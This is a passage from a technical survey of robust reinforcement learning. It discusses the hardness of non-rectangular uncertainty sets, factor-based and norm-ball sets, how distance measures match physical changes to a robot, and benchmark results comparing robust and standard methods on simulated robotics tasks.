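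Comparing the sets by volume exaggerates the practical effect of rectangularity, because the robust value depends only on the worst kernel in the set. For small Euclidean radii, the loss in value is roughly proportional to a sum over state-action pairs, where each term is how often the policy visits the pair times how far the worst kernel shifts that pair's row. If a policy visits $N$ pairs equally often, a rectangular set allows a shift of $\beta$ in every row, while a shared budget of $\beta$, spread evenly, allows only $\beta/\sqrt N$ per row. Rectangularity therefore makes the loss about ten times as large when the policy visits 100 pairs equally often, and makes no difference when it spends all its time on one pair.

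### Sets that link several states

Without any rectangularity assumption, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Wiesemann and colleagues proved this by reducing an integer feasibility problem to policy evaluation over a polytope of kernels, as *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts.

In Grand-Clément's graph-based proof, each vertex of a graph is a state with a single action. Nature picks one distribution $p$ over the vertices, and every next state follows $p$ regardless of the current state. A move between two vertices joined by an edge earns a reward of 0, and any other move, including staying put, earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of one half and a separate start state, the return is $1-p^\top Ap$, where $A$ is the graph's adjacency matrix.

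The return is lowest when $p$ makes consecutive vertices joined as often as possible. Spreading $p$ evenly over the largest clique, meaning the largest group of vertices that are all joined to each other, achieves this. The process then earns a reward only when it draws the same vertex twice in a row, so if the clique has $\omega$ vertices, the worst-case return is $1/\omega$. Computing this return therefore gives the size of the largest clique, and finding that size is a classic NP-hard problem.

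The set in this proof belongs to a family that researchers had proposed as a tractable alternative to rectangularity. In a factor-based set, also called r-rectangular, every row is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i,\qquad w^i\in\mathcal W^i.$$

The mixing weights $u_{sa}$ are fixed, and nature chooses each factor $w^i$ from its own set. The original papers claimed that these problems are tractable, but Grand-Clément shows that this holds only when rewards do not depend on the next state. Otherwise, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with one factor, and the best policy may need to use the history. In his two-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33. A policy that observes the first transition and then assumes the kernel is of the kind that transition suggests guarantees −2.66.

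When the condition holds, factor-based sets are easy to solve but do not remove the conservatism. Nature's best choice for each factor is the distribution with the lowest expected next value. That choice is the same in every state, so nature gains nothing from choosing separately for each row. The worst-case value is therefore the same as for the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains the factor-based one. This means no factor-based set can represent the cart, whose true worst case differs from the rectangular one. The main benefit of factors is statistical, because a learner may be able to pool data from the many rows that share a few unknown distributions.

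Other sets, such as the "lightning does not strike twice" set, let the transitions depart from the nominal ones only a fixed number of times. If the decision maker can see each departure, the planner can add the number remaining to the state and solve the larger problem by the usual recursion. A k-rectangular set generalises this. Once nature has fixed the transitions in some states, the set of transitions it can choose from in the others must be one of at most $k$ sets, and the planner keeps track of which one applies. If friction could take only two values in the cart example, $k$ would be 2, because the transitions from one position determine those from the other. With a continuous range of friction, no finite $k$ is enough. *Dual Formulation* reports that later work found k-rectangular and factor-based sets to be either equivalent to s-rectangular ones or intractable.

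*Dual Formulation* itself studies a single norm ball around the whole table, $\|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta$, where $\hat P$ is the nominal kernel. Nature can be thought of as first dividing the budget $\beta$ among the rows, which gives each pair a radius $b(s,a)$. For any fixed division, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and the worst kernel has the rank-one form described earlier, with a pattern $k$ scaled by $b$. The robust return of a policy is then

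$$J^\pi-\max_{b,\,k}\;\frac{\gamma\,x\,y}{1+\gamma\,z}.$$

Here $J^\pi$ is the nominal return, and $x=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,b^\pi(s)$ is the sum over states of the policy's average radius $b^\pi(s)$, weighted by the nominal discounted visits $d^\pi(s)$. The drop in the expected next value per unit of radius, under the nominal values $V^\pi$, is $y=\sum_s k(s)\,V^\pi(s)$. Dividing by $1+\gamma z$ corrects for how the altered transitions change later visits, where $z=\sum_s k(s)\,V_b^\pi(s)$ and $V_b^\pi$ is the nominal value function when $b$ replaces the reward. Nature now searches over $SA+S$ numbers instead of $S^2A$.

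This does not yet prove that the problem is easy, but Wiesemann and colleagues' hardness result doesn't carry over, because their reduction turns each constraint of an integer programme into a face of a polytope and a norm ball has only one constraint. *Dual Formulation* concludes that the problem is "potentially tractable", and its algorithms for evaluating a policy did much better than brute-force search in experiments. The theory requires a radius small enough that every kernel in the ball is valid, which again rules out tables that contain zeros.

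### Matching the set to the change

A set's distance measure matters as much as its radius. Suppose a simulated robot's position after each step is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The real robot might be heavier and land 1 cm short on every step, or someone might push it 1 m on 5 per cent of steps. The table shows how far each change is from the simulator.

| Change | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein |
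|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier robot | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 cm |
| Heavier robot, simulator noise of 0.1 cm | 1.00 | 50 | 1 cm |
| Occasional push | 0.05 | about 250 | 5 cm |

A total variation ball of radius 0.1 contains the pushes but not the extra weight, and a KL ball of radius 1 does the reverse. A more precise simulator would make the KL ball exclude the extra weight as well. A Wasserstein ball of radius 5 cm contains all three changes, but it also allows nature to move the robot 5 cm short on every step, which may be far worse than any of them.

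The next table applies the same reasoning to the main approaches.

| Approach | Heavier robot | Sudden push | Wrong reward | New next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-square ball | If the simulator is noisy enough | Only to places the noise already reaches | Needs a separate reward set | No |
| Total variation ball | Rarely, unless the radius is near 1 | Yes, if pushes are rare | Needs a separate reward set | Yes |
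| Contamination set | Rarely | Yes, if pushes are rare | No | Yes |
| Wasserstein ball | Yes, if each step changes little | Yes, if pushes are rare or weak | Needs a separate reward set | Yes, within the transport budget |
| Altered actions | Partly, as a constant opposing action | Only if the motors could cause it | No | Only if another action leads there |
| Adversarial forces | Partly, as a constant force | Yes, on the chosen body parts | No | If a force can cause it |
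| Domain randomisation | On average over the training range | Only if training includes pushes | Only if training varies it | If the simulator can produce it |
| Policy penalty | No general guarantee | No general guarantee | Yes, within the matching reward set | No general guarantee |

Unlike the full contamination set, Hwang and Hong's neighbour-only version excludes next states that no action reaches in training.

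A wrong reward can harm a policy's behaviour only during learning. Once the policy is fixed, changing the reward changes only its score. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, therefore corrupts the rewards during training and tests the resulting policies on the original task.

### Tests across methods

An earlier benchmark, *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), shows how much depends on training against the right change. It compared five methods built on the actor-critic algorithm TD3, using Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each test varied three physical parameters over wide ranges. Friction in Hopper, for example, ranged from 0.1 to 3, with a nominal value of 1. One of the methods, M2TD3, trains an adversary that picks the worst parameters in the range, and its critic takes those parameters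 as an input. Scores are normalized so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

| Method | What varies in training | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | Physical parameters, chosen by an adversary | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | Physical parameters, at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Adversarial forces | Pushes on the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Noisy action robustness | Actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

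The two methods that trained on the tested parameters did best. The action-robust method did worse than no protection, although it had usually beaten its own baseline in Tessler and colleagues' tests. Scores vary a lot between training runs, with a reported spread of 1.16 for domain randomisation's worst case and 1.01 for M2TD3's, so the gap between these two methods' scores is not reliable.

Zouitine and colleagues left out deep methods that learn only from the nominal model. They consider these methods more mathematically founded but weaker in practice, because the methods cannot use transitions from the rest of the set. Such methods would be at a further disadvantage on the benchmark's Hopper task, where the nominal model is outside the test set: its torso mass is 3.53, while the test masses range from 0.1 to 3.0.

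The ranking of methods also changes between studies. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method consistently beat both M2TD3 and a PPO version of domain randomisation when physical parameters were altered at test time.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of disturbances, with more than 60 tasks in which the agent's observations, rewards, actions and environment can be disturbed. The paper tests four robust methods, none based on a divergence ball. One, OMPO, did much worse when Ant's gravity and wind varied or Hopper's body changed shape. On two robot-arm tasks where features of the scene changed together, such as an object's position and colour, a method designed to handle misleading correlations held up better than two others. These disturbances were already present in training, so the tests measure learning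 under disturbance more than protection against new disturbances.

*RobustRLlib* is the broadest comparison. Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving, across 220 combinations of task and change. In the locomotion tasks, they changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 to 40 per cent. They trained most methods only on the nominal task or on a fixed log of data from it. They trained each algorithm five times and scaled the scores so that a weak reference policy got 0 and a strong one got 100.

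Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes became more severe. The next table compares families of methods, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The first column of numbers compares methods with the algorithms they build on, where the benchmark includes those algorithms. The second compares the whole family with the average of all six standard algorithms.

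| Family | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule or inputs | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changed learning rule or inputs | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generated futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

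Much of the advantage in the second column comes from strong base algorithms. The last family gains 9.8 points over the standard average but only 2.5 over the algorithm all its members use, and the interval for the 2.5-point gain includes zero. Training time also matters, since two of the three methods behind the 5.5-point gain trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for their base algorithm, PPO.

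Panaganti and colleagues' robust fitted Q-iteration is the method closest to the theory of divergence balls. It belongs to the third family, which has the smallest gain over the standard average. The table does not isolate this method's effect, because the family's average includes other methods and the benchmark has no matching base algorithm for comparison.

Methods with guarantees did not beat heuristics in these tests. On Hopper, domain randomisation with SAC was the best online method under changed dynamics. When observations or actions changed, the best online method was one that trains an adversary to distort observations and penalises policies that react strongly to small distortions.

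But the comparison does not test the guarantee. Hopper's simulator is deterministic, so changing gravity alters nearly every next state, and the total variation distance between the original and altered transitions is then 1. Robust fitted Q-iteration used a radius of 0.5 on Hopper, so its set excludes the altered robot. It also had to learn from a fixed log, whereas domain randomisation could vary gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10 per cent in training, the same parameters that the main locomotion tests change.

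Knowing the parameters in advance is not always enough either. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths of randomisation. Narrow ranges often improved on nominal training, but broad ranges did not consistently do better than narrow or moderate ones, even in tests where only the broad ranges overlapped with the new conditions.

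Some important changes do not fit the usual sets. When Chen and colleagues delayed Hopper's actions by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), the strongest robust policies lost about two-thirds of their score. With such a delay, the next state depends on the current state and an earlier action, not the one just chosen. No fixed transition kernel over the same states and actions can describe this. A rectangular set in which the kernel can change at every step covers the delay only if each row's set includes the outcomes of any action that might have come before.

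A policy can also earn a high return while violating safety limits. In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomisation with PPO matched the 99.6 per cent success rate of SPiDR, a method that also limits costs. However, 84 per cent of SPiDR's episodes stayed within the allowed joint-limit cost, while none of the episodes with domain randomisation did.

The last experiment in *RobustRLlib* used a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and instructions. Strong blur changed the images by 13 per cent but cut performance to a third of its normal level. A brightness change altered the same images seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. If a ball were defined by the size of the image change, any radius large enough to include the brightness change would also allow far more damaging ones.
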